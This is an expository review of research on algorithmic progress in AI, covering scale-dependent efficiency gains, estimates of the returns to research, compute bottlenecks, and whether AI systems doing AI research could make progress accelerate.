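Earlier research is divided on whether a new architecture can change the scaling exponent. Gundlach and colleagues cite several studies in which different architectures and optimizers had nearly the same exponent, and one speech study in which transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs.

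The assumed 2-fold saving from mixture of experts may be too low. A commenter in *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, argues that most comparisons train these models on too little text. The commenter reads published results as showing that, with the right amount of text for each design, the saving is 3-fold when one eighth of the network is active and 6-fold when one thirty-second is. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with larger gains, 7-fold at 10^22 operations and 20-fold at 10^20, both growing with scale. These studies disagree about the size of the effect, but replacing the assumed factor of 2 with 7 would raise the total to about 12,000-fold and make progress even more dependent on scale.

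### Other retraining studies

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed sorting innovations by whether their benefits depend on scale. They trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. Changes they expected to help at any scale, such as rotary encoding and normalisation, together gave a gain of up to 3.5-fold. Changes they expected to help only with more computing made the smaller models worse and made roughly no difference to the larger ones.

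That fits scale dependence, but breaking even is weak evidence of large gains later. Sanderson and colleagues relied on published results to estimate those gains. The original transformer matched or beat translation systems that had used 23 to 52 times as much computing, so they estimate a 20- to 50-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues project a somewhat higher gain of 77-fold for 2017 budgets.

Some innovations save less compute as models grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen and Hall (2025) carefully tuned and compared ten rules for updating a network. Inventors of new rules had often claimed that they made training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW did. The best group, which includes the Muon rule from the GPT-2 contest, was 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Wen and Hall blame the inflated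 claims partly on poorly tuned baselines, a risk in every ablation study. If the LSTMs in the Gundlach experiments were less well tuned at larger sizes, the transformer's advantage would seem to grow faster with scale than it does.

The results of *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) differ most clearly from those of the other studies. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one published training recipe and one public text dataset, then trained models on combinations of recipe and dataset with up to 10^19 operations. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss isn't a fair measure for comparing models trained on different text.

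Replacing the 2019 recipe with the 2025 one made training 3.7 times as efficient. Replacing the 2019 text, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with a heavily filtered selection from the whole web made training 12 times as efficient. If the two gains were independent, together they would multiply to 44-fold. Making both changes gained only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, so these gains overlap too, at least when measured in computing.

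The result conflicts less with the Gundlach accounting than it seems to. Patel and Han's 2019 and 2025 recipes are both transformers, so their comparison excludes the switch to the transformer, which dominates Gundlach's total. Gundlach and colleagues kept the training text fixed in their experiments, so they could not have detected gains from better text. Together, the two studies suggest that, once the transformer existed, small trainers gained more from better text than from better network designs.

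It is unclear whether the same holds at the frontier. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too, and that strict filtering leaves so little text that developers must train on it many times. Forethought cites a study claiming that with enough computing power it is best not to filter at all. The results also depend on the choice of tests. One collection, rich in legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because little of that material helps models answer simple questions in everyday English.

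However, Epoch AI points out in its newsletter that models improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent methods can't easily explain that, but better data can. None of these experiments covers the later stages of training, in which models practise solving problems. Forethought thinks the methods used in those stages probably depend on scale too, but knows of no clean measurement.

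### Progress at a fixed budget

For developers whose budgets grew along the trend for notable models, the 3,360-fold gain from better methods between 2012 and 2023 works out to 2.1-fold a year. For small training runs, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. Moore's law would have delivered 32-fold in ten years, so on this estimate small training runs gained less from better methods than from better chips.

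Forethought makes a similar comparison for 2017 to 2025, using the paper's earlier, higher figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute budgets followed the historical trend, and about every 13 months when they were fixed at 10^18 operations. Nearly all the progress at the fixed budget still came from replacing LSTMs with transformers.

The measured rate also depends on the older method chosen for comparison. Suppose a developer picks one mixture-of-experts design and trains larger copies of it as its budget grows about fourfold a year. The developer's efficiency relative to ordinary transformers stays constant, assuming the saving is the same at every scale. Its efficiency relative to LSTMs rises 63% a year, by the figures in the paper's earlier version, because the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. Both figures are correct, but a researcher who saw only the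 second would infer a steady flow of new ideas.

This is the neural-network counterpart of chess engines adapting to bigger computers, and most statistical estimates can't detect it. Ho, Denain and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that the computing needed might fall faster in large runs than in small ones, but they had too little data to test this and assumed a single rate.

Anyone measuring whether ideas are getting harder to find risks crediting researchers with gains that came from larger budgets. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that this would bias estimates of r upwards. The bias could be large. Growth of 2.1-fold a year is a continuous rate of 74%, and growth of 1.3-fold is 27%. Dividing each rate by the same growth in research effort gives an r almost two thirds lower with the second figure.

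More computing power may also make some ideas easier to find. At 10^15 operations, the transformer's advantage was small enough that tuning an older design well could hide much of it, and Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods might hurt performance in small tests but improve it in large ones. Forethought argues that such methods become easy to notice as computing power grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a crude version would beat an LSTM by a wide margin. On this view, ideas were easy to find in the past decade partly because computing power grew.

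## Research effort and returns to research in AI

Methods for building AI models have improved quickly by almost every measure, but the number of people working on them has also grown quickly. In the newsletter *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's staff has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022, a continuous growth rate of 85% a year. Tadepalli cites almost the same estimate based on headcounts at several leading AI companies.

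### Progress per person

If training efficiency triples every year, which is about the best-supported rate for pre-training up to 2023, its continuous growth rate stays at 110%. Research productivity is this growth rate divided by research effort. Because staff grows 2.3-fold each year, research productivity falls by 57% a year, or 12-fold over three years. Research productivity in computer chips took more than 35 years to fall that far.

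AI also improved more in that time. Efficiency that triples every year rises 27-fold in three years, while transistor counts took over nine years to rise as much. If λ is 1, these growth rates give a β of 85/110, or 0.77. Each doubling of efficiency then cuts research productivity by about 41%, compared with 13% for a doubling of the transistor count and about 90% for a doubling of US total factor productivity. On these figures, each doubling makes new ideas harder to find by a larger factor in AI than in chips, but by a much smaller factor than in the economy as a whole.

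Research productivity would have fallen less if progress has sped up since the first reasoning models. By one calculation from the combined scale of AI tests, efficiency grew 1.8-fold a year before April 2024 and 13-fold a year afterwards. That would more than quadruple the continuous growth rate and offset about 21 months of staff growth. Research productivity would then have fallen about 3-fold in three years instead of 12-fold. The 13-fold estimate is very uncertain, though, and even if it is right, the growth rate would have to more than quadruple again every 21 months to keep research productivity level.

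Duplicated work would change the explanation for the fall but not its size. If λ is 0.5, a 2.3-fold increase in staff speeds up progress only as much as a 1.5-fold increase would without duplication. Harder ideas then account for a 34% fall each year, and duplication accounts for the rest. The estimate of β halves along with λ, to 0.39, so r stays at 1.3.

Many of the new employees are also not researchers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a company's headcount may not track its number of researchers, and they ask AI companies to publish staff numbers by role and seniority. OpenAI has had a large consumer business since late 2022, so its sales, legal and support teams may well have grown faster than its research teams. If the number of researchers grew only 1.6-fold a year, research productivity would fall by 37% a year. Some researchers also work on new products or abilities that no measure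 of training efficiency captures.

Headcount leaves out the expensive computing that researchers use for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs of its released models. If this computing has grown faster than the staff, research effort has grown faster than headcount.

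### Authors and papers

Erdil and colleagues measure effort by the number of different people who published on a subject. They use OpenAlex, a free catalogue that labels research papers with the concepts they cover. For image recognition, they count everyone who published a paper labelled with both "computer vision" and "deep learning". Ho and Whitfill count papers instead, which gives more weight to people who publish more.

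Both counts miss ideas from other fields. Residual connections, for example, which let information skip past a layer of a neural network, were developed for image recognition and later used in the transformer. A count of papers on language leaves out that work, but adding every paper on image recognition would include a lot of research that never helped a language model.

Researchers can also publish on a subject without trying to make anything more efficient. Someone who uses linear programming to schedule buses may count as a linear programming researcher, but a programmer who speeds up a commercial solver without publishing does not. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that the average quality of researchers may have changed as these fields grew. If newcomers were less able, the estimates of r are too low.

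### Staff at the leading companies

Counting the staff of the leading companies includes people who don't publish, but it leaves out academics, independent programmers and smaller companies. Ho and Whitfill note that OpenAI often builds on academic research. They expect both staff and computing to have grown more slowly in universities than in AI companies, so a broader count would give slower growth in effort and a higher estimate of r. They also note that ideas developed with little computing may not work in the largest models, which favors the narrow count.

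A single company's staff can also grow quickly in percentage terms because it starts small. Tadepalli reports that research and engineering staff across the AI sector grow only about 23% a year. Measured against sector-wide staff, research productivity falls by 19% a year, a third of the rate measured against OpenAI's staff. Neither count is obviously right, because OpenAI's staff did not produce all of OpenAI's progress, and much of the wider sector does work that doesn't affect how efficiently anyone trains a language model.

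### Mixing people and computing

A third approach combines people and computing into one measure of effort. If L is the number of staff, K the amount of computing for research and s the share of the research budget spent on computing, effort grows at the rate

g_I = s × g_K + (1 − s) × g_L.

Cunningham and colleagues derive this rule by assuming that companies spend sensibly. If another dollar of computing produced more progress than another dollar of salaries, a company would shift money to computing until both produced the same amount. At that point, a 1% increase in an input that takes up two thirds of the budget raises total effort by two thirds of 1%. If companies misjudge how much each input helps, the weights reflect their beliefs instead of the true effects.

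Ho and Whitfill apply the rule to OpenAI. In 2024, the company spent about $1 billion on computing for research and $700 million on salaries, which puts computing's share at 59%. Counting only research staff, and including their shares in the company and a wider range of research costs, raises it to about 75%. They use the average, 67%. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at a continuous rate of 130% a year, or 3.7-fold, and its staff at 85%. Effort therefore grew at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or 1.15. With efficiency growing at 1.1, this gives

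r = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96.

The uncertain budget share hardly affects the result, since r is 0.99 with a share of 59% and 0.93 with a share of 75%.

A larger problem is that 130% is the growth rate of spending, while the rule requires the growth rate of the amount of computing. The amount grows faster than spending because computing gets cheaper. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, the amount grows at about 156%, effort grows at 133%, and r falls to 0.83.

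The table applies all these counts to the same rate of progress, a tripling of efficiency each year.

| What counts as effort | Growth per year | Yearly fall in research productivity | r (growth of efficiency divided by growth of effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 19% | 5.3 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 57% | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's staff and spending on computing | 3.2-fold | 68% | 0.96 |
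| The same, allowing for cheaper computing | 3.8-fold | 73% | 0.83 |

The estimate of r varies more than sixfold depending only on which count is used. Research productivity falls in every row, so the conclusion that progress takes increasing effort is much better supported than any particular value of r.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate an r of about 1 from similar data. They assume that staff and experimental compute both triple each year, so total effort also triples, whatever share of the budget each one gets. They infer the growth in experimental compute from the growth of the world's stock of AI chips, because companies don't publish their own figures. They leave out the compute used to run AI systems as research assistants. That was probably a small part of effort when their figure for efficiency was estimated, but it has since grown quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the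 share of its research compute used to run its own coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Dividing total research spending by a price index would avoid the need for budget shares, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no suitable index for AI research, where the price of computing falls but wages do not. Dividing by wages, as Bloom and colleagues do, would ignore that fall and so understate the growth of research effort.

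### Estimates of r

The table lists estimates of r for AI and related software. The ranges cover 90% of the probability, except for Tadepalli's, which covers 95%.

| Field | Measure of effort | r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | – | Ho and Whitfill |
| AI companies | Staff and computing | about 1 | – | Cunningham and colleagues |
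| AI companies | Staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Image recognition | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | Authors | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| SAT solvers | Authors | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | Authors | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
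| Algorithms in general | Programmers and graduates | about 4 | – | Forethought |

Ho and Whitfill's two estimates of returns to research for language models differ by a factor of two, mostly because one measures effort by the number of papers and the other by OpenAI's staff and computing. Both assume that efficiency roughly triples each year. The paper-based estimate of about 1.9 implies that the number of papers grew at a continuous rate of very roughly 50% a year, less than half the rate for OpenAI's staff and computing. The range for this estimate lies entirely above 1, but it doesn't account for the possibility that papers are the wrong measure of effort. The estimate based on OpenAI's figures falls below that range.

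The two estimates for image recognition are close, but both rely on the finding that efficiency doubled about every nine months, so an error in that rate would affect both. Tadepalli lists a third estimate, by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, of 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Tadepalli's own estimate differs from the others mainly in its numerator, which is meant to measure how much less computing a trained model needs to do a given task. Tadepalli therefore gives half the weight to the falling price of using open-weight models, which implies growth of 117% a year. The other half is split equally among the estimates for training language models (99%), for image recognition (92%), and for the part of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on scale (9%). The weighted average is 92%, and dividing it by staff growth of 86% gives an r of 1.07. With the 9% figure alone, r would be about 0.1.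 Tadepalli acknowledges that the periods don't match, since the prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and the staff figures start in late 2022.

Even if everyone agreed on how to count research effort, uncertainty about efficiency growth would leave r uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of efficiency growth from 3-fold to 10-fold a year. If effort triples each year, 3-fold efficiency growth gives an r of 1, and 10-fold growth gives an r of 2.1.

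Forethought argues that these measures understate r because they miss some kinds of progress. Improvements made after training, such as better prompts and tools, combine with better training, and Forethought thinks this could raise r by up to a factor of two. New abilities that no efficiency measure captures might double it again. Forethought's best guess for r is therefore between about 1 and 4. Both factors are judgements, and some newer efficiency estimates already include later stages of training, so applying the first factor to them would count some gains twice.

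### What one growth rate can show

Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and yearly author counts for each of their four fields without a detailed record. The Jones law has three unknown parameters, β, λ and θ, and their random version adds a fourth for how much chance affects progress. Many combinations of these parameters fit a single rate of progress equally well.

They deal with this using Bayesian inference, which starts with a broad range of possible values and updates it with data. The starting distributions for β and λ each have a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.08 to 12.7, so r starts with a median of 1 and a 90% range of 0.027 to 37.5. They then give more weight to combinations of β and λ that would probably have produced the measured rise in efficiency, given the growth in the number of authors.

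How much the data narrow this range depends largely on how much efficiency rose. Dividing the growth rates gives r only once growth is steady. A field's growth is usually close to steady after efficiency has risen several thousandfold, but after a ninefold rise its growth rate may still depend heavily on where it started.

| Field | Period | Rise in efficiency | Growth in authors per year | Simple ratio | Median r | Top of range divided by bottom |
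|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 2012–2022 | 10,000-fold | 64% | 1.45 | 1.44 | 3 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 1,400-fold | 8% | 4.17 | 3.54 | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 21-fold | 46% | 1.66 | 1.58 | 8 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 9-fold | 7% | 1.51 | 1.08 | 13 |

The rises in efficiency follow from the doubling times that Erdil and colleagues used, and the growth in the number of authors follows from their simple ratios. The range of estimates is narrowest where efficiency rose most. In image recognition and reinforcement learning, the median estimate is almost the same as the simple ratio, so the method mainly adds a range to that ratio.

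For linear programming, the starting assumptions lower the estimate of r from 1.51 to 1.08. Erdil and colleagues had to assume a typical initial speed of progress, and chose the speed at which efficiency and effort grow steadily together. They warn that this choice matters a lot when there is only one data point. When progress is much slower than the assumed speed, the method tends to attribute part of the gap to low returns.

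Even the narrow range for image recognition depends on these assumptions. Suppose λ is 0.2 and β is 0.25, so that r is 0.8, and the number of authors grows 64% a year. Efficiency could still have grown by the measured average of 92% a year if its growth had slowed from about 180% in 2012 to 64% in 2022. Erdil and Besiroglu could not estimate a rate for each year, so they could easily have missed such a slowdown. This case gets a low probability under their method partly because the starting distribution puts only a one-in-eight probability on λ being below 0.2.

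The method's estimates of λ are another reason for caution. The medians for the four fields range from 1.26 to 2.14, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic, but they hope that r is still reasonably accurate, because errors in λ and β can cancel out. Stockfish is the only program in this group with a record detailed enough to check the simple ratio, which was almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. The ratios for the other four fields may be equally misleading.

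### The rates behind the solver estimates

Erdil and colleagues use a doubling time of two years for SAT solvers, which is an inference rather than a measurement. They based it on the abstract of Fichte and colleagues' comparison of old and new solvers, according to which algorithms contributed at least as much as hardware. Hardware doubles every two years under Moore's law, so they assumed the same rate for algorithms. This rate gives a 1,400-fold gain over 21 years.

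Moore's law, however, describes the number of transistors on a chip. Koch and colleagues found that processor speed rose only 20-fold over about the same period. If SAT solvers also became 20 times as efficient, their efficiency grew about 14% a year instead of 35%, and the simple ratio drops from 4.17 to 1.7. That would remove most of the gap between SAT solvers and the other fields.

The linear programming rate is measured, but mixed-integer programming, a similar field, progressed faster. Koch and colleagues found that mixed-integer solvers became 50 times as fast over the 20 years in which linear programming solvers became nine times as fast. If the number of researchers in mixed-integer programming also grew 7% a year, its ratio would be 2.7, compared with 1.5 for linear programming. The same companies often develop both kinds of solver, so it is hard to count each field's researchers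 separately.

The rate for reinforcement learning is for practice, not computing, so r for computing was probably lower than 1.58.

### Do older fields have lower returns?

Under the Jones law, research productivity falls as efficiency rises, but the returns to research, r, stay the same because λ and β are constants. People often expect r to fall as a field matures, but that would require β to rise or λ to fall, which would mean changing the law.

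Estimates of r show no clear pattern by the age of the field. Three of the four software fields are old, and their estimates differ. Linear programming, which dates from the 1940s, has an r of about 1, and chess engines have about 0.8, but SAT solving has the highest estimate of the four. Image recognition with deep learning, which took off in 2012, has estimates between those for linear programming and SAT solving. Computer chips are more than half a century old, and Bloom and colleagues' figures give them an r of 5 if λ is 1. Forethought cites an r of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though it thinks both may be somewhat too high. The later figure is lower, but it covers only one type of chip, so the difference may not be due to age.

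Forethought's estimate that r is about 4 for algorithms in general, which seems to show high returns in mature fields, depends on the size of the problems. Forethought divides a median improvement of 28% a year, which Sherry and Thompson's study of textbook algorithms found for problems with a billion items, by growth in effort of about 7% a year. With a million items, the median improvement is 15% a year and r is about 2. With a thousand items, it is 6% and r is about 0.9. The effort figure is based on the number of programming jobs in the US, which rose 12-fold between 1970 and 2014, and on similar growth in computer science degrees. Few programmers or graduates try to invent faster algorithms, and Forethought says it is especially cautious about this result.

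Counts of effort also distort the comparison between young and old fields. Very few people published on image recognition with deep learning in 2012, so the number of authors could grow 64% a year, even though many of the newcomers had already worked on image recognition with other methods. If their earlier work contributed to later progress, effort grew more slowly than the count of authors, and r is higher than estimated. In an old field, small errors in the growth of effort change the ratio a lot. If effort in linear programming grew 4% a year instead of 7%, its ratio would be 2.7, and at 10% it would be 1.1.

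The simple ratio has the opposite bias in young fields because it counts their fast early gains as normal returns, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. With so few fields and such wide ranges, a moderate decline or rise in r with age could easily go unnoticed.

Forethought argues that r must fall eventually because it expects a physical limit to what any method can achieve with a fixed amount of hardware. At that limit, more research brings no further progress, so r is zero. No one knows how far AI is from such a limit. To find out whether r has started to fall, researchers would need to measure a field's efficiency in the same way in two periods and count its researchers in both. SAT solving is a promising candidate because Biere and colleagues have run competition winners from 1992 to 2022 on the same type of machine. Their results could be combined with yearly author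 counts to estimate r separately for the 1990s and the 2010s.

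## What the returns imply if AI systems do the research

People did the research behind nearly all the records discussed so far, and making a chess engine or language model more efficient did not increase the number of researchers. This is changing in AI. Chan and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. If AI systems did all the research, each gain in efficiency would also enlarge the workforce, because more AI systems could run on the same chips. Forecasters care so much about the value of r because whether progress then speeds up or fades depends on it.

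### The threshold at r = 1

Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and research effort is the number of them that the chips can run. Effort then rises in proportion to efficiency, and the Jones law reduces to an equation in A alone:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(−β) I^λ

I = kA, where k is a constant

(dA/dt)/A = θ k^λ A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β (equivalently, if r is above 1), the growth rate rises as A rises. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls because ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce expands.

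Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in their report for Forethought with an example in which one AI system writes a research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double efficiency, after which two systems can run on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and even an infinite series of doublings would take only eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but r is 0.63 in the first and 1.7 in the second.

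The next table extends the example to other values of r, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes one month. Three of the values are Davidson and Houlden's central estimate for image recognition (1.2) and the two ends of its range.

| r | Length of each doubling, relative to the one before | Efficiency after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 46-fold |
| 1 | the same | 4,096-fold |
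| 1.2 | 0.89 times | infinite after 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times | infinite after 2.5 months |

Infinite efficiency is impossible, so the law must fail at some point. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested it only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how many researchers there are.

Even if progress slows over time, it could be fast at first. With an r of 0.7, efficiency would rise about 30-fold in ten months. Forethought tentatively compares this with the improvement that leading AI systems now make in a year from better methods, better chips and more spending combined.

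Forethought considers an acceleration plausible because most of its estimates of r are above 1. Davidson and Houlden's central estimate also suggests an acceleration, but their range extends from near-stagnation to an explosion within months.

These estimates also measure a slightly different quantity from the one the argument depends on. The number of AI systems doing research depends on how much computing it takes to run a trained model, while most estimates of r use the computing needed to train one. Better training methods make each system more capable but don't increase the number of systems. Chan and colleagues show that the condition stays the same if a gain in capability is worth a proportional increase in numbers, but they call that assumption potentially questionable.

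### How quickly progress would speed up

The value of r determines whether progress speeds up, but how quickly it speeds up depends on λ − β, since each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's estimates for three areas of AI, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months, and progress that would take a year at today's pace then takes five weeks.

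Ho and Whitfill consider a λ this high unrealistic. With a λ of 0.5 and a β of 0.36, r is the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 44 months.

Neither calculation includes the jump in research effort when AI systems first take over the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. In one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. But if λ is as low as the Stockfish estimate of 0.39, a thousandfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only 15-fold. The first systems able to do the research might also be very expensive to run. Forethought considers the possibility that they need thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's, in which case ten million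 of them would do the work of a few thousand people.

According to Chan and colleagues, a large training run can last three months or more, so doublings every few weeks would have to come from improving existing models or from much shorter runs.

### Experiments need computing too

The main objection to this argument is that AI systems doing research also have to test their ideas. If the hardware is fixed, a larger workforce has no more computing power for experiments than a smaller one.

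Ho and Whitfill's budget figures for OpenAI show how much this could matter. With computing's share at two thirds, research effort is

I = E^(2/3) L^(1/3),

where E is experimental compute and L is the number of researchers, whether human or AI. If E is fixed and L rises in proportion to A, effort rises only with the cube root of A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/3 − β), so acceleration requires r to be above 3.

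Dividing r by three and keeping the threshold at 1 is equivalent. The estimate for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, the one for image recognition from 1.26 to 0.42, and the one based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 0.96 to 0.32. Every central estimate for machine learning is now below 1, and only the top of the range for language models, which falls from 3.21 to 1.07, stays above it. SAT solvers would also stay above 1, but there is no reason to think that their developers spend two thirds of their budgets on computing.

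This formula assumes that computing keeps the same share of the budget whatever it costs. Companies might instead replace scarce computing with careful thought, or they might find that extra researchers are useless without more experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to find out which by estimating the elasticity of substitution. This is the percentage by which a company increases computing per researcher when wages rise 1% relative to the price of computing.

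| Elasticity of substitution | What it means | Condition for acceleration on fixed hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Researchers can make up for scarce computing | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Each input keeps a fixed share of the budget | r above 3, if computing's share is two thirds |
| Below 1 | Scarce computing puts a ceiling on effort | β below zero |

The last condition is by far the hardest to meet, because it requires ideas to get easier to find as efficiency rises. Even a fixed team of humans would then make accelerating progress.

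### One dataset, two answers

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took wages from financial statements where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. They measured the price of computing as the rental cost per operation of the chips each company was probably using. They compared changes in computing per employee with changes in the ratio of wages to computing prices.

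Their first model gives an elasticity of 2.58, so researchers can easily substitute for compute. The second measures experimental compute by the number of experiments it can run at nearly the scale of the company's largest models. This gives an elasticity of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and large experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

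The models give different results because computing became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. Suppose the price of an operation halves and the largest training run grows eightfold, so an experiment of that size costs four times as much as before. If computing is measured in operations, a company that now spends a larger share of its budget on it seems to be replacing people with something cheaper. If it is measured in experiments, the company is spending a larger share on something that has become more expensive, which suggests that the company can't do without them.

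The data are too weak to settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A wrong ratio would not matter if it stayed constant, but the assumption also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason. The first estimate is also fragile, since it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of computing differently.

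### Cheaper experiments and smaller ones

Forethought replies to the objection by arguing that better methods also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If each doubling of efficiency halves that compute, the same chips can run twice as many experiments, and acceleration again requires only an r above 1.

In Whitfill and Wu's second model, better training methods don't reduce the computing that experiments need. A company that finds a better method normally uses it to train a better model with the same amount of computing, not an equally good one with less, so a test at the scale of the new model needs as much computing as a test at the scale of the old one did. Forethought's reply therefore works for experiments that remain informative at a fixed level of capability, but not for those that must be run at the scale of the best models.

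AI systems might also learn more from small experiments. If a run one thousandth the size of the largest one is just as informative, a company can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu note that a fixed gain like this speeds up progress but does not change the condition for acceleration. To change it, AI systems would have to keep getting better at extrapolating. Chan and colleagues point out that scaling laws already allow predictions from very small runs, though it is hard to see in such runs how much an improvement helps if its benefit depends on scale.

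### Better choice of experiments

AI systems might also get more out of the same computing by choosing experiments well, a skill researchers often call taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured part of this skill with eight research tasks, including selecting training data and adapting trained models. The AI system under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip for up to 40 hours, and it was the same in every run so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. At least two human experts attempted each task under the same conditions, and their best attempt set the standard.

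The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and every three months from then on. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, and one with a human expert cost $9,123.

Final scores have improved less dramatically. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration. Recent models have therefore improved more at reaching a good result quickly than at finding a much better one. Jaffe and Sherburn found no components that were new to the research literature in 540 submissions by AI systems. The human experts didn't produce any either.

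The tasks are also easier to learn from than much of the research at AI companies, because the researcher gets a fast and reliable score after each attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drops were not statistically significant. Each task also provides the problem, so the tasks don't test whether an AI system can choose one worth solving.

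The feedback loop depends more on the trend in the multiplier than on its current value. A constant multiplier of 2.3 would give research a one-time speedup, whereas a multiplier that rises with each generation of models would work like a growing supply of experimental compute. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts when superhuman AI will arrive. The share of simulations in which improving taste alone leads to runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and the trend behind it is less than a year old.

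A test based on the GPT-2 training contest is less encouraging for automated research. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found the first speed-ups cheaply but made little further progress once spending reached the low thousands of dollars per run. The returns to spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. The two results are compatible if current systems are good at finding and combining known methods but run out of ideas sooner than people do.

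### A 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much a better AI system has to help with research for the loop to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In their data, 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold rise in effective compute, so on fixed hardware, gaining one point requires about 15% more efficiency. With an r of 1, that efficiency gain takes about 15% more research effort. If each extra point of capability makes research more than 15% more productive, progress accelerates without more people or chips.

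They estimate the actual gain at about 9% per point by spreading a fourfold productivity gain over 16 points. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold, and a twofold gain would be only 4% per point. But 9% per point is an average over more than a year in which AI systems became much more useful for research, so the most recent points were probably worth more than the first ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to keep rising.

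The threshold depends on r. It is about 19% with the Stockfish estimate of 0.83, but about 8% with Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models, in which case a gain of 9% would be enough. The conclusion that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining therefore depends on r as well as on how much AI helps researchers.

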